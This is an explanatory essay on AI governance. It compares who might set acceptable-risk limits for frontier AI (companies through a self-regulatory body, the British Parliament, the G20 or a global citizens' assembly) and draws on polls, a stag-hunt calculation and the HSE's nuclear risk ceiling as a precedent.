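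Polls on policy are good evidence that most Americans want more caution, but they don't give the regulator a limit on risk. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. In another, 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Oddly, the pause was more popular than regulation, though some people may only have been objecting to data centres.

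### Who should set the limits for AI?

AI companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He may be right, since societies accept deaths from cars for similar reasons. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.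 A government agency oversees that body, but Austin points out that SAFA has no equivalent oversight.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) takes the opposite view. This committee of British MPs wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The first gap it lists in Britain's current arrangements is that they don't define acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

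Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants an international agreement. On November 30, 2026, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four includes a limit on acceptable risk. Independent checks may also be hard to carry out, because Britain's AI Security Institute sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

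Burnham will have to persuade governments that agreed to something much weaker in September. The G20's members backed an American framework that favours using existing regulators for AI over creating new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, decide how much risk is acceptable. They compare AI developers to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but who can each leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. With one rival, the company should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 40% likely to do the same. With five rivals who decide independently,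 it has to think each is at least 83% likely to slow down. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators can create this much trust while the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds.

| Who would set the limits | Who could remove them | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, through SAFA | The companies themselves | No regulator to back it up |
| The British government | British voters | Strong in Britain, weak over developers abroad |
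| G20 governments | Voters, in some of the countries | Depends on each country's laws |
| A global citizens' assembly | Nobody | None of its own |

The assembly would represent the people at risk better than the other bodies, but it would need governments to enforce its decisions. Within its borders, a national parliament can both represent the people at risk and enforce its decisions, without waiting for the G20.

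Britain has already set risk limits for nuclear power in public. In 1987 Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable for public comment. The HSE did so the next year, and its ceiling of 1 in 10,000 comes from that work. Parliament could debate a similar ceiling for AI now. No one can yet calculate the risk from many of the dangers, so until they can, inspectors would have to enforce the ceiling for those dangers through limits on what models can do.
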